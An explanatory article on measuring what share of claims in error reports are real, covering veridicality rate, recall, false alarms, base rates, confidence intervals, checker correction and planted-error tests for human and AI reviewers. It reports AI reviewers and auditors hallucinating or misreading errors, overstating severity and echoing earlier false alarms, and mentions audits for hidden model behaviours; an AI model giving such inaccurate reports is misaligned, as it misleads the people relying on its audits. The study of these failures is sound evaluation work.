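# Are reported model errors real? Measuring true and false claims in error reports

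## What an error report claims and when a claim counts as real

An error report lists claims that particular things are wrong with a piece of work, such as a computer program, a scientific paper, a doctor's note, an AI model's answer, or the behaviour of the model itself. People have long written such reports in code review, peer review and auditing. AI systems now write them too, sometimes in bulk. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track of its 2026 meeting, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

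An error report may list errors that don't exist, no matter who writes it. Anyone who wants to act on the report or compare two reviewers needs to know what share of the listed errors are real. That share is hard to measure because a claim that something is wrong can be partly right.

An *error claim* is a single statement in a report that a specific thing is wrong, and someone can check it separately from the report's other statements. The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that makes the claims. When a reviewer examines a model, researchers usually call the reviewer an auditor.

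### The parts of a claim

Suppose a user tells a model that a train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 13:10 and covers 280 km. The user asks for the average speed to the nearest whole number, and whether a car averaging 70 km/h would be slower. The model answers:

> The journey takes 3 hours 30 minutes, or 3.3 hours. Dividing 280 km by 3.3 hours gives an average speed of about 85 km/h. A car averaging 70 kph would need 4 hours, so the train is half an hour faster.

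A reviewer reads this and lists five errors:

1. Three and a half hours is 3.5 hours, not 3.3, so the speed should be 80 km/h. Serious.
2. The answer mixes "km/h" and "kph". Serious.
3. The answer rounds the speed to a whole number and loses precision. Moderate.
4. The answer leaves out how long the car would take. Moderate.
5. The answer converts 280 km into miles incorrectly. Serious.

In each claim, the reviewer asserts that something exists in the answer, that it is at a certain place, that it is wrong for a certain reason, and that it matters to a certain degree. Some of these assertions can be true while others are false. The answer does mix two abbreviations where the reviewer says it does, and mixing them is untidy, but it isn't a serious error. The answer also rounds the speed, but that isn't a mistake because the user asked for a whole number.

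A correct location is weak evidence that the rest of a claim holds. In a real audit reported in *Veritas* (2026), an AI auditor read the programs that grade AI agents' work on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Of its 723 findings, 715 cited code that exists, but only 158 survived when a second AI system tried to refute each one.

A report's severity claim can also be false when its other claims are true. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes sample comments from CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed a function that should open files only inside a single folder. It correctly objected that the function compares just the beginning of the file path, so a folder with a similar name would get through. It also warned that opening the file in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities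 or restrictions". McAleese and colleagues describe the sample as containing a genuine catch but overstating severity elsewhere.

Some researchers include evidence as a further part. Kim and colleagues, for example, divide a criticism of a paper into its target, the criticism itself and the supporting evidence. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, sets a stricter standard. It requires each finding to identify the faulty component and its version, give a complete example of the fault (a "witness"), include a control or a trace to the source, and state the effect on the evaluation. Writing a claim this way takes more work but makes it much easier to check.

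### What a check can find

Checking a claim can end in at least seven ways. The train answer gives an example of each, with two claims added at the bottom.

| Outcome | Claim about the train answer | Where the claim fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real and important | 3.3 hours should be 3.5 | Nowhere |
| Nitpick | Mixed "km/h" and "kph" | Severity |
| Real but already known or intended | Speed rounded to a whole number | Reason: the user asked for it |
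| Misreading | Car's travel time missing | Existence: the last sentence gives it |
| Hallucinated error | Wrong conversion into miles | Existence and place: there is no conversion |
| Right place, wrong reason | 3.3 hours is wrong because the journey takes 4 hours 30 minutes | Reason |
| Not checkable | The route is really longer than 280 km | Unknown: the user never named the route |

Misreadings and hallucinated errors are easy to confuse, and published terminology does not distinguish them. A misreading gets something in the material wrong, often by declaring it absent. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models. The expert who checked the criticism pointed to eight lines and an equation in which the paper corrects for that bias. A hallucinated error concerns something that is not in the material.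 *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim in a peer review hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts it or does not support it, which covers both cases. One of its examples, a reviewer falsely saying that a paper lacks a baseline comparison, would be a misreading in the table above.

The "intended" outcome depends on knowledge that may not be in the material. In an example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reported that a particle physics paper left out details needed to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the CERN collaboration keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. A reviewer from another field could reasonably have called the same claim real.

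A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers judged whether code for hardware circuits contained a bug, and the researchers audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections. In 94%, the reviewer had cited the real defect. Among the weakest results, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. Counting only its verdicts would credit it with many bugs it had not found.

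Claims that nobody can settle need their own category, because the way they are counted can change a result substantially. In *Veritas*, the researchers ran 70 of the findings as concrete tests, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. One test crashed, and the other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution did not get a perfect score in the researchers' setup. If the 32 unsettled findings count as false, 51% of the findings were real, but if they are excluded, the figure is 95%.

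### Why "true" and "false" are not enough

Many studies merge these outcomes into two. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) illustrates the problem with this. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, 24 of which each contained one planted flaw. The auditor could query the models but not look inside them. It reported 1,132 problems, of which 43 could not be checked. Of the other 1,089, 655 (60%) failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, and so counted as "false".

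Liu and Yang then sorted the 655 failures. In 412 of them, the reported feature was in the model and in the right direction, but smaller than the check's threshold. Another 79 claims held for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all the checkable claims, were not found. The auditor therefore reported trivial features far more often than it made features up. But Liu and Yang chose the sorting thresholds after seeing the results and set no lower limit on "smaller", so the 412 include some features so slight that calling them real is generous.

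*Veritas* had a similar mix. The second AI system rejected 565 findings, 83% of them as intended design or overstated severity and only 4% as invented numbers or misread code. It had instructions to reject a finding if it had any doubt, so some of the 565 may have been sound.

Other reviewers fail in the opposite way. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave AI models solutions to mathematics problems that human annotators had verified as correct. One author then read 50 of the errors reported by one model, Ministral-3-14B. Forty-one were wrong, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake by the annotators. In one of the wrong reports, the model wrote that a multiplication "is correct, but the unit isolation is logically inconsistent".

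Judging severity better would have prevented much of what the *Veritas* auditor got wrong, but it would have helped little with Ministral, whose claims someone has to check against the arithmetic. A reviewer can't tell which problem they have from a single percentage of false claims.

### The veridicality rate

The *veridicality rate* is the number of real error claims divided by the number of error claims that someone checked. "Veridical" means in agreement with reality. The term is rare, and most researchers call the same quantity precision or correctness. McAleese and colleagues say informally that a critic is more precise if each claim it makes is more likely to be true.

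Of the five claims about the train answer, 20% are real if only important errors count, and 40% are real if nitpicks count too. The rate rises to 60% if a claim counts whenever the thing it describes is present, since the answer does round the speed. Kim and colleagues' results also depend on the criteria. Scientists rated 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, but only 60.0% were correct, significant and well evidenced.

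The rate covers only the errors that the reviewer reported. A reviewer who finds one real error and overlooks ten still scores 100%.

### What false claims cost

The most obvious problem is the time it takes to sort the claims. The 45 scientists who worked with Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. Sorting can be a burden even when the reviewer has found the important error. In the stroke study, the auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first, but it reported an average of ten problems per run on flawed models and more on models with no planted flaw. Liu and Yang conclude that a program should check each claim before a person reads it.

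A false claim can also damage correct work. A user who accepted the objection to rounding would replace a whole number with an unwanted decimal. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that when a second AI system repairs whatever the first one flags, each false alarm wastes a repair cycle on something that was already right. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Lin and colleagues note that false claims in peer review can mislead the people who decide whether to publish.

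In an audit of a model's behaviour, a false claim can be worse than no claim. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares methods for getting a model to disclose hidden behaviours. It treats silence as merely unhelpful but a confident wrong answer as damaging, because such an answer can send an auditor after a false hypothesis.

False claims may also spread from one reviewer to the next. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor examined work that had passed through a chain of AI agents. On error-free work where an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor claimed a defect in 34.6% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 74.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5. On 7,996 error-free cases where no agent had raised an alarm, it claimed no defects. The cases that drew false alarms may have looked more suspicious to begin with, which could explain some of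 the gap. Even so, a second reviewer's agreement with the first is not necessarily independent evidence of an error.

False error reports can also end up in training data, because developers often train models with programs that mark answers right or wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), one such program rejected half of the 15,704 answers in one category, although all 15,704 had been certified as equivalent to the correct answer. A model trained with that program would lose reward for the correct answers it rejected.

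Published error counts have the same faults. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examines 606 flags that an automatic checker raised against AI answers. It classifies 284 as true hallucinations, 235 as errors by the checker, and 87 as the result of differences between sources or between versions. Reporting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the count.

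### Three decisions behind every rate

Anyone who measures a veridicality rate has to decide what counts as one claim, what counts as real, and who decides.

The unit of counting matters because reviewers repeat claims and combine several into one. The objection to "3.3 hours" could count as one claim or as two (a wrong conversion and a wrong speed). In the cardiology study, 47% of the individual flags were true hallucinations, but grouping the flags into 160 distinct entries lowers the share to 37%. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted errors in 565 notes by AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation. Grouping the errors that a single correction would fix reduced their 618 verified findings to roughly 265 distinct errors.

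The standard for "real" can matter even more. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two sets of instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. Neither figure is simply correct. A physician on the team reviewed nine suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine genuine.

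Whether a claimed error counts as real also depends on who judges it and what they can see. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), AI auditors checked numbers in papers that an AI agent had written. In one round, they could read the agent's notes on how to compute each number. When the researchers removed the notes and had the contested numbers audited again, the new audit contradicted 17 of the 40 errors reported in that round.

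## The measures and how to calculate them

Once an evaluator has settled what counts as a claim, what counts as real and who decides, the veridicality rate V takes one division. With R real claims and F false ones:

V = R / (R + F)

A reviewer who makes 40 real claims and 10 false ones scores 40/50, or 80%.

Suppose the report also contains 10 claims that nobody can check. The 80% then covers only the other 50. An evaluator can still put bounds on the rate for all 60 by treating the U uncheckable claims first as false and then as real:

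Lower bound = R / (R + F + U) = 40/60 = 67%

Upper bound = (R + U) / (R + F + U) = 50/60 = 83%

Applying the 80% to the whole report assumes that uncheckable claims are real as often as checkable ones, which is doubtful if they can't be checked because they are vague. For the *Veritas* findings that the researchers ran as tests, the bounds are 51% and 97%, too far apart to be of much use.

A reviewer can also raise V by reporting fewer claims. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI code review, points out that precision rises whenever a filter mostly removes claims that are likely to be wrong, and that the published figure doesn't show how many real errors were removed with them. If a filter removes 15 of the 50 checked claims, 8 false and 7 real, V rises from 80% to 94% (33 of 35), and the reader never learns about the 7 real errors. Kwon would not mark a run as complete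 until someone has audited the claims it dropped.

### Recall, false alarms and discrimination

Recall is the number of distinct errors reported divided by the number present. If the material contains 80 errors and the 40 real claims describe 40 different ones, recall is 50%. Calculating recall requires a complete list of the errors, which evaluators rarely have for natural material. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024), a study of false alarms in vulnerability detection, leaves recall out for that reason.

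F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × V × recall / (V + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 62%

A reviewer with a V of 80% and a recall of 50% gets the same F1 as one with a V of 50% and a recall of 80%. The first misses half the errors, while the second makes one false claim for every true one. Which reviewer is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so F1 is a poor substitute for V and recall.

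The false alarm rate is harder to define for free-form reports, because nobody can count the wrong claims a reviewer could have made but didn't. Evaluators therefore count items instead. If a reviewer reports an error in 1 of 10 error-free programs, the false alarm rate is 10%. If the same reviewer flags 9 of 10 faulty programs, the catch rate (recall with items as the unit) is 90%.

*Discrimination* is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, here 80 percentage points. It is zero for a reviewer who flags everything and about zero for one who flags at random.

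Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used this measure on AI judges that checked whether the internet standards cited in an answer were still in force. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 answers that cited a replaced standard. It also wrongly flagged 8 of 48 answers that cited a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so its discrimination was 79 points. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and wrongly flagged 9, for 58 points. In a pilot, a smaller open model flagged almost every old citation, including those that were correct on the date in question, so it would have looked competent if judged only by its catch rate.

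The false alarm rate also depends on which objections count. When an answer cited the current standard, Claude never claimed that the standard had been replaced, but it raised some other objection to 19 of the 48 answers. Its false alarm rate on those answers was 0% if only claims that the standard had been replaced counted, and 40% if any objection counted.

### Why the rate depends on how common errors are

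Suppose a reviewer gives one verdict per item, faulty or fine. A share p of the items contain an error (the prevalence), and the reviewer flags a share r of those. The remaining 1 − p are error-free, and the reviewer flags a share a of them. Correct flags then make up pr of all items and false alarms make up (1 − p)a, so

V = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

For 1,000 items, with r at 90% and a at 10%:

| Prevalence | Faulty items flagged | Error-free items flagged | V |
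| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

The reviewer has the same recall and false alarm rate in every row. V falls because there are more error-free items that can trigger false alarms. At 1% prevalence, perfect recall would raise V to only 9%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 15%. Raising V to 90% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

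People get this wrong in medicine too. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a screening test that is positive in about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. The chance that someone who tests positive has cancer also depends on how common the cancer is and how often healthy people test positive, so the 86% alone doesn't show that they almost certainly have it.

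Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that the same effect would overwhelm systems that look for intruders in network traffic. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) calculated the resulting workload for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, checking them would take almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

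For the same reason, a V measured on error-rich material does not apply to ordinary material. Erbacher notes that research datasets tend to contain far too many attacks, and cites one that is 40% attacks. The reviewer in the table above would have a V of 86% at that prevalence and 8% at 1%. Evaluators who plant errors in half their items face the same problem, but they can avoid much of it by publishing r and a, so that readers can calculate V at their own prevalence.

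This works only if r and a stay the same in the new setting. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the medical equivalents as stable for practical purposes, but notes that study design and population can change them. The assumption looks weaker for error reports, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones and a long program has more places where a false alarm can occur than a short one.

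### Two quantities called "false positive rate"

In the 10% row of the table, the reviewer flags 10% of the error-free items, and 50% of the flags are false. Researchers call both figures the "false positive rate."

*A Novel VAPT Algorithm* (2023), which evaluates scanners for web applications, calculates the false alarm rate by dividing false positives by all the cases with no vulnerability. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) instead measures the share of reported findings that are false. Its researchers reviewed 360 findings and judged 22.2% to be false positives, so V, the share that are true, was about 78%. Statisticians call the share that are false, 1 − V, the false discovery rate. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* calls it the "false alarm rate", which is also the name of the first measure.

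The false positive rate and the share of positive results that are wrong can differ widely, even for the same test. In a worked example in *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on medical AI, the first is 12.5% and the second is 38.5%.

Erbacher collected conflicting formulas for "false alarm rate" from papers on intrusion detection. Some of the formulas count missed attacks, which raise no alarm. One of the papers compared rates from several others even though those rates came from different formulas. The safest way to interpret a reported false alarm rate is to check its denominator. A study that includes no error-free items cannot have measured a false alarm rate in the sense used here.

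### What to count

Kim and colleagues count single criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper. The human reviews in their study contained 1 to 72 criticisms, and the AI reviews contained 2 to 5 because the instructions limited them to five.

When reports differ this much in length, the averaging method matters. Suppose one report makes 72 claims, half of them real, and three others make four claims each, all real. Pooling the claims gives 48 real out of 84, or 57%. Averaging the four reports' own rates gives 87.5%. The pooled rate suits someone who has to sort all 84 claims, and the average suits an author who will receive one report. However, a single long report can dominate the pooled rate, and one false claim in a four-claim report lowers that report's rate by 25 points.

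A report with no claims has no veridicality rate, since the formula would divide zero by zero. Evaluators have to leave such reports out of the average and should state how many there were. Scorers can also mistakenly count claims in an empty report. Kwon's first attempt at scoring by hand produced six verdicts for four runs whose answers were empty, and Kwon then rebuilt the scoring method and measured everything again.

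Duplicates can change the result more than averaging does. If a scanner reports one real flaw 30 times and makes 10 separate false claims, 75% of its alerts are real but only 1 of its 11 distinct claims is. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compares ways of finding vulnerabilities in a Java application, and some tools produced more real alerts per vulnerability than others. Comparing tools by alerts can therefore favour the more repetitive one. The extra alerts may help a developer understand a flaw, but they also take time to read. Counting distinct errors is more clearly right for recall, because counting the same error twice could push the figure above 100%.

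Comparisons between studies also need matching denominators. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up a much smaller share of the errors in their AI-written clinical notes than in any published audit. Only one comparison used the same denominator for both studies, measuring the share of notes that contained a given class of error, and its two figures were close, at 15.4% and 18%.

### How precise the rate is

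Fifty checked claims give only a rough estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate v among n claims, the 95% interval is

[v + z²/2n ± z√(v(1 − v)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 40 of a reviewer's 50 claims are real, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the reviewer's true rate of real claims runs from 67% to 89%. So two reviewers who score 75% and 85% on 50 claims each may be equally good.

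A simpler formula, v ± 1.96√(v(1 − v)/n), treats the estimate as normally distributed and is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If all 50 claims are real, its interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 observations, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

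Both formulas assume that the claims are independent, which they rarely are. A reviewer who misreads one table may make five false claims about it. When n claims come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same group, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When 200 claims come from 20 reports of 10 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same report is 0.2, the effective sample size is 200/2.8, or about 71. If 160 of the claims are real, the interval widens from 74–85% to 69–88%. With a correlation of 1, the claims in each report are either all right or all wrong, so the 200 claims count as 20. Liu and Yang treated 72 runs as 24 because their three audits of each model always agreed.

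The correction can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests AI models in strategic games, compares Wilson intervals with intervals from resampling whole groups of trials. For the four individual models, the resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider. Because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, each trial provided roughly a seventeenth as much information as an independent trial would.

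Accounting for clustering can also make an apparently significant result inconclusive. Kwon ran several AI code reviewers three times on each of eight cases with a planted defect. One version of Kwon's pipeline found the defect in 18 of 24 runs, and an outside tool found it in 9. If the 24 runs were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019). But the three runs on a case usually all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon repeated the test using cases rather than runs as the unit, p rose to 0.109. More runs on the same eight cases would not have solved this. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases.

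The effective sample size is an approximation that assumes groups of similar size, but the number of claims per review ranges from 1 to 72. An estimate of ρ from only a few groups is also unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals adjusted for clustering missed their stated coverage in small samples.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

These intervals don't account for mistakes by whoever checks the claims. If an AI checks them, its errors shift the measured rate, and checking more claims will not remove the shift.

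Let the checker's *sensitivity* be the share of real claims it accepts and its *specificity* the share of false claims it rejects. The claims it accepts are a mixture of real ones and false ones that slipped through:

Observed rate = sensitivity × V + (1 − specificity) × (1 − V)

Solving for V gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

V = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

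Suppose a checker accepts 300 of 500 claims, or 60%. On claims that people have labelled, it accepts 90% of the real ones and rejects 70% of the false ones. The corrected rate of real claims is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. With 250 real claims and 250 false ones, the checker would accept 225 of the real claims and 75 of the false ones, which matches the total of 300.

A checker that accepts too many false claims can still understate V. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a checker with these error rates overstates V when the true value is below 75% and understates it above 75%. At a true value of 90%, the measured V would be 84%, because the checker rejects more real claims than it accepts false ones. Two reviewers of different quality therefore look more alike than they are.

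The correction comes at a price in precision, since sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Leaving aside some adjustments for small samples, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval extends either side of the corrected rate by

1.96 × √[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − V)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + V² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)

Here o is the observed rate among n claims, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of false and real claims that people have labelled. With 50 of each, the corrected 50% has an interval of about 35% to 65%. Running the checker on an unlimited number of claims would narrow it only to 37–63%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had this problem with 48 labelled examples for each of two conditions. The corrected difference between the conditions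 could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 points.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the checker distinguishes real claims from false ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. If a checker accepts 60% of real claims and 50% of false ones, J is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten percentage points.

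Sometimes no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that looks for failures by agents handling transactions. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and only human checks could show whether there were no failures or the judge had missed them all. For batches with flagged failures, the researchers present their corrected figures only as an order of magnitude, because they had measured the judge's sensitivity across types of failure and the formula requires its sensitivity for single turns of a conversation.

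The checker's sensitivity and specificity also have to be the same on the new claims as on the labelled ones. If they are, Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of real claims changes, whereas some newer methods become biased. The correction does not account for new claims being harder to judge.

### Measuring agreement between checkers

Evaluators often have two people check the same claims and report how well they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything real will agree most of the time without looking closely. *Cohen's kappa* tries to remove the agreement that would arise by chance:

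Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In kappa, chance agreement is how often two people would match if each said "real" and "false" as often as they actually did, but their answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The trouble starts when most claims are real. Consider two sets of 100 claims, each checked by two experts who agree on 90:

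| | Mostly real | Evenly split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say real | 88 | 45 |
| Both say false | 2 | 45 |
| Only the first says real | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says real | 5 | 5 |
| Chance agreement (kappa) | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each expert says "real" 93% of the time, so chance alone would produce 87% agreement, which leaves little room to do better. If one expert calls every claim real and the other doesn't, kappa is exactly zero, however often they agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and still got a kappa of 0.00. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had the same problem when annotators checked an AI system's output and judged most of it correct. A study of a reliable error reviewer would have it too.

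*Gwet's AC1* uses the same form of equation but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "real" answers. This never exceeds 50%, and it shrinks as the answers become more one-sided. In the first set it is 13%, which gives an AC1 of 0.89. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, found the same pattern in psychiatric diagnoses, including pairs of raters with 90% agreement, a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. Kim and colleagues use it to measure agreement between their experts.

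AC1 is not a safe replacement for kappa, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. If two people never read the claims and each say "real" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of claims. Kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about 0.78. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites an objection by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measure. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for values above 0.6, don't apply to AC1.

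Kappa's low value for the mostly real claims also reflects how little the experts agree on which ones are false. They agree that most are real, but of the 12 claims that at least one expert called false, both called only 2 false. Publishing the four counts would let readers see this disagreement, which AC1 hides.

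## Tests with planted errors and error-free controls

When two experts disagree about an error claim, there may be no way to settle who is right. Many tests of reviewers therefore add errors to material that seems sound, so that the evaluator knows that each planted error exists, where it is and why it is wrong.

### How to run such a test

The evaluator inserts one error into a paper, program or model and records it in an answer key. The reviewer gets the altered item without the key. If one of the reviewer's claims matches an entry in the key, the error counts as found. OpenAI tested CriticGPT partly this way, on bugs that people had inserted into code.

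A planted error has to be detectable from the material the reviewer sees. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions. In one example, a 2.25-fold speed-up was changed to 2.5-fold in one passage, while the results still gave 2.25. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place, checked that a reviewer could detect each error, and froze the answer key before scoring. Two AI models found only 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check figures and claims. Without the detectability check, the rates could have been low because the errors were impossible to find.

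The reviewer also has to be blind: nothing except the error itself should reveal that an item was altered. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) first planted flaws by adding sentences that named them. A keyword search for the same phrases found all of the flaws. When the researchers instead deleted evidence or rewrote passages in ordinary prose, the search found 2 of 11.

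Clean controls are items with no planted error, mixed in with the altered ones. They keep the reviewer from assuming that every item is faulty, and they let the evaluator measure the false alarm rate. The evaluator should set the rules for judging claims before seeing any claims. Otherwise it is easy to loosen the definition of a match until a near miss counts.

### Why planting alone measures only recall

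An answer key can confirm only the claims that match a planted error. A reviewer who reports the planted error and nine other problems gets the same recall as one who reports the planted error alone. The other nine could be false claims or real errors by the original author.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, found 71 of them and made 512 comments. If each catch took one comment, the other 441 were not about planted errors, and GPT-5.5's veridicality rate could be anywhere from 14%, if those comments were all false, to 100%, if they were all real. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30 errors and made 125 comments, so its rate could be anywhere from 24% to 100%, but the higher minimum doesn't mean it is more reliable than GPT-5.5.

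Litvak says plainly that the benchmark measures recall and not precision, and that measuring precision would take experts to check every comment.

The benchmark reveals a weakness that a count of real and false claims would not show. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. The remaining text contained no contradiction, so a reviewer would have had to notice that something was missing. But Litvak only spot-checked the errors and the matching, so a few of the 100 may be invalid.

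### The audit of clinical prediction models

Liu and Yang also checked the additional claims. Their audit of stroke models, published in November 2026, is therefore one of the few planted-error tests that measure both recall and a veridicality rate.

Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial, a public dataset of 19,435 patients. They used four kinds of model, training one of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each model. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as patients aged 80 or over with a particular type of stroke. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, so that older patients, for example, appeared safer. The third had an implausible step in predicted risk, such as a sudden rise above age 69.

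This gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones. Liu and Yang assigned random identifiers to all 32 and committed the answer key and judging rules before the first audit. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, in separate sessions, by sending it data for invented patients and reading its predictions. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws and allowed an empty list of problems, but it named the three kinds of problem to report.

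Before the first run, Liu and Yang noticed that when a query crashed, the error message exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, which would have broken the blinding. They fixed this and logged all 1,219 queries. None was an attempt to look inside the tool or the model.

GPT-6 Astra had to report each problem in a form that a program could check. For a step, it gave the input, the cut point and the size. The report matched a planted step if it named the right input and direction and its cut point was off by no more than 10% of the input's range. A report that didn't match a planted flaw still counted as real if the program found the problem in the model and its size met a threshold of 0.25 in log-odds, a scale for risk. For a patient with a 20% risk, a step of 0.25 raises the risk to 24%, while a planted step of 1.0 raises it to about 40%.

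GPT-6 Astra missed the planted flaw in 3 of 72 runs, all on the same model, which had the smallest planted reversal. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reported problems to fail the check, but 60% did.

Most of those failures described something that was in the model. Adding them back in two steps changes the veridicality rate a great deal:

| What counts as real | Real claims | Veridicality rate |
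| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the preset check | 434 of 1,089 | 40% |
| Also counts if present on average but under the threshold | 846 of 1,089 | 78% |
| Also counts if true for at least 5% of patients | 925 of 1,089 | 85% |

Only the 40% figure follows the preset rule. Liu and Yang added the other categories after seeing the results and set no lower limit on effect size for them. Of the 412 effects under the threshold, 409 were steps in tree-based models, whose predictions always change in steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to move a 20% risk to about 22.5%. One in eight steps would move that risk by less than a percentage point.

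The prompt called for problems that a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected. Few reviewers would want to correct a change of less than a point, so the 40% is the better estimate of the share of reports worth reading. The 85% is better for judging how often GPT-6 Astra described something that wasn't there, though some of the remaining 15% may also have been true of the particular patients it invented.

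Even the 40% includes reports that matched a planted flaw, which passed automatically. These made up at least 69 of the 434 passes. Without them, at most 36% of the reports were real.

Confirmation rates also differed widely between kinds of claim, which the pooled rate doesn't show. The check confirmed 62% of the reports about subgroups and 41% of those about steps, but only 19% of the checkable reports that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. For more than half of those direction reports, the check did not find the reported error at all. Lowering the size threshold would therefore confirm many additional step reports but no additional direction reports.

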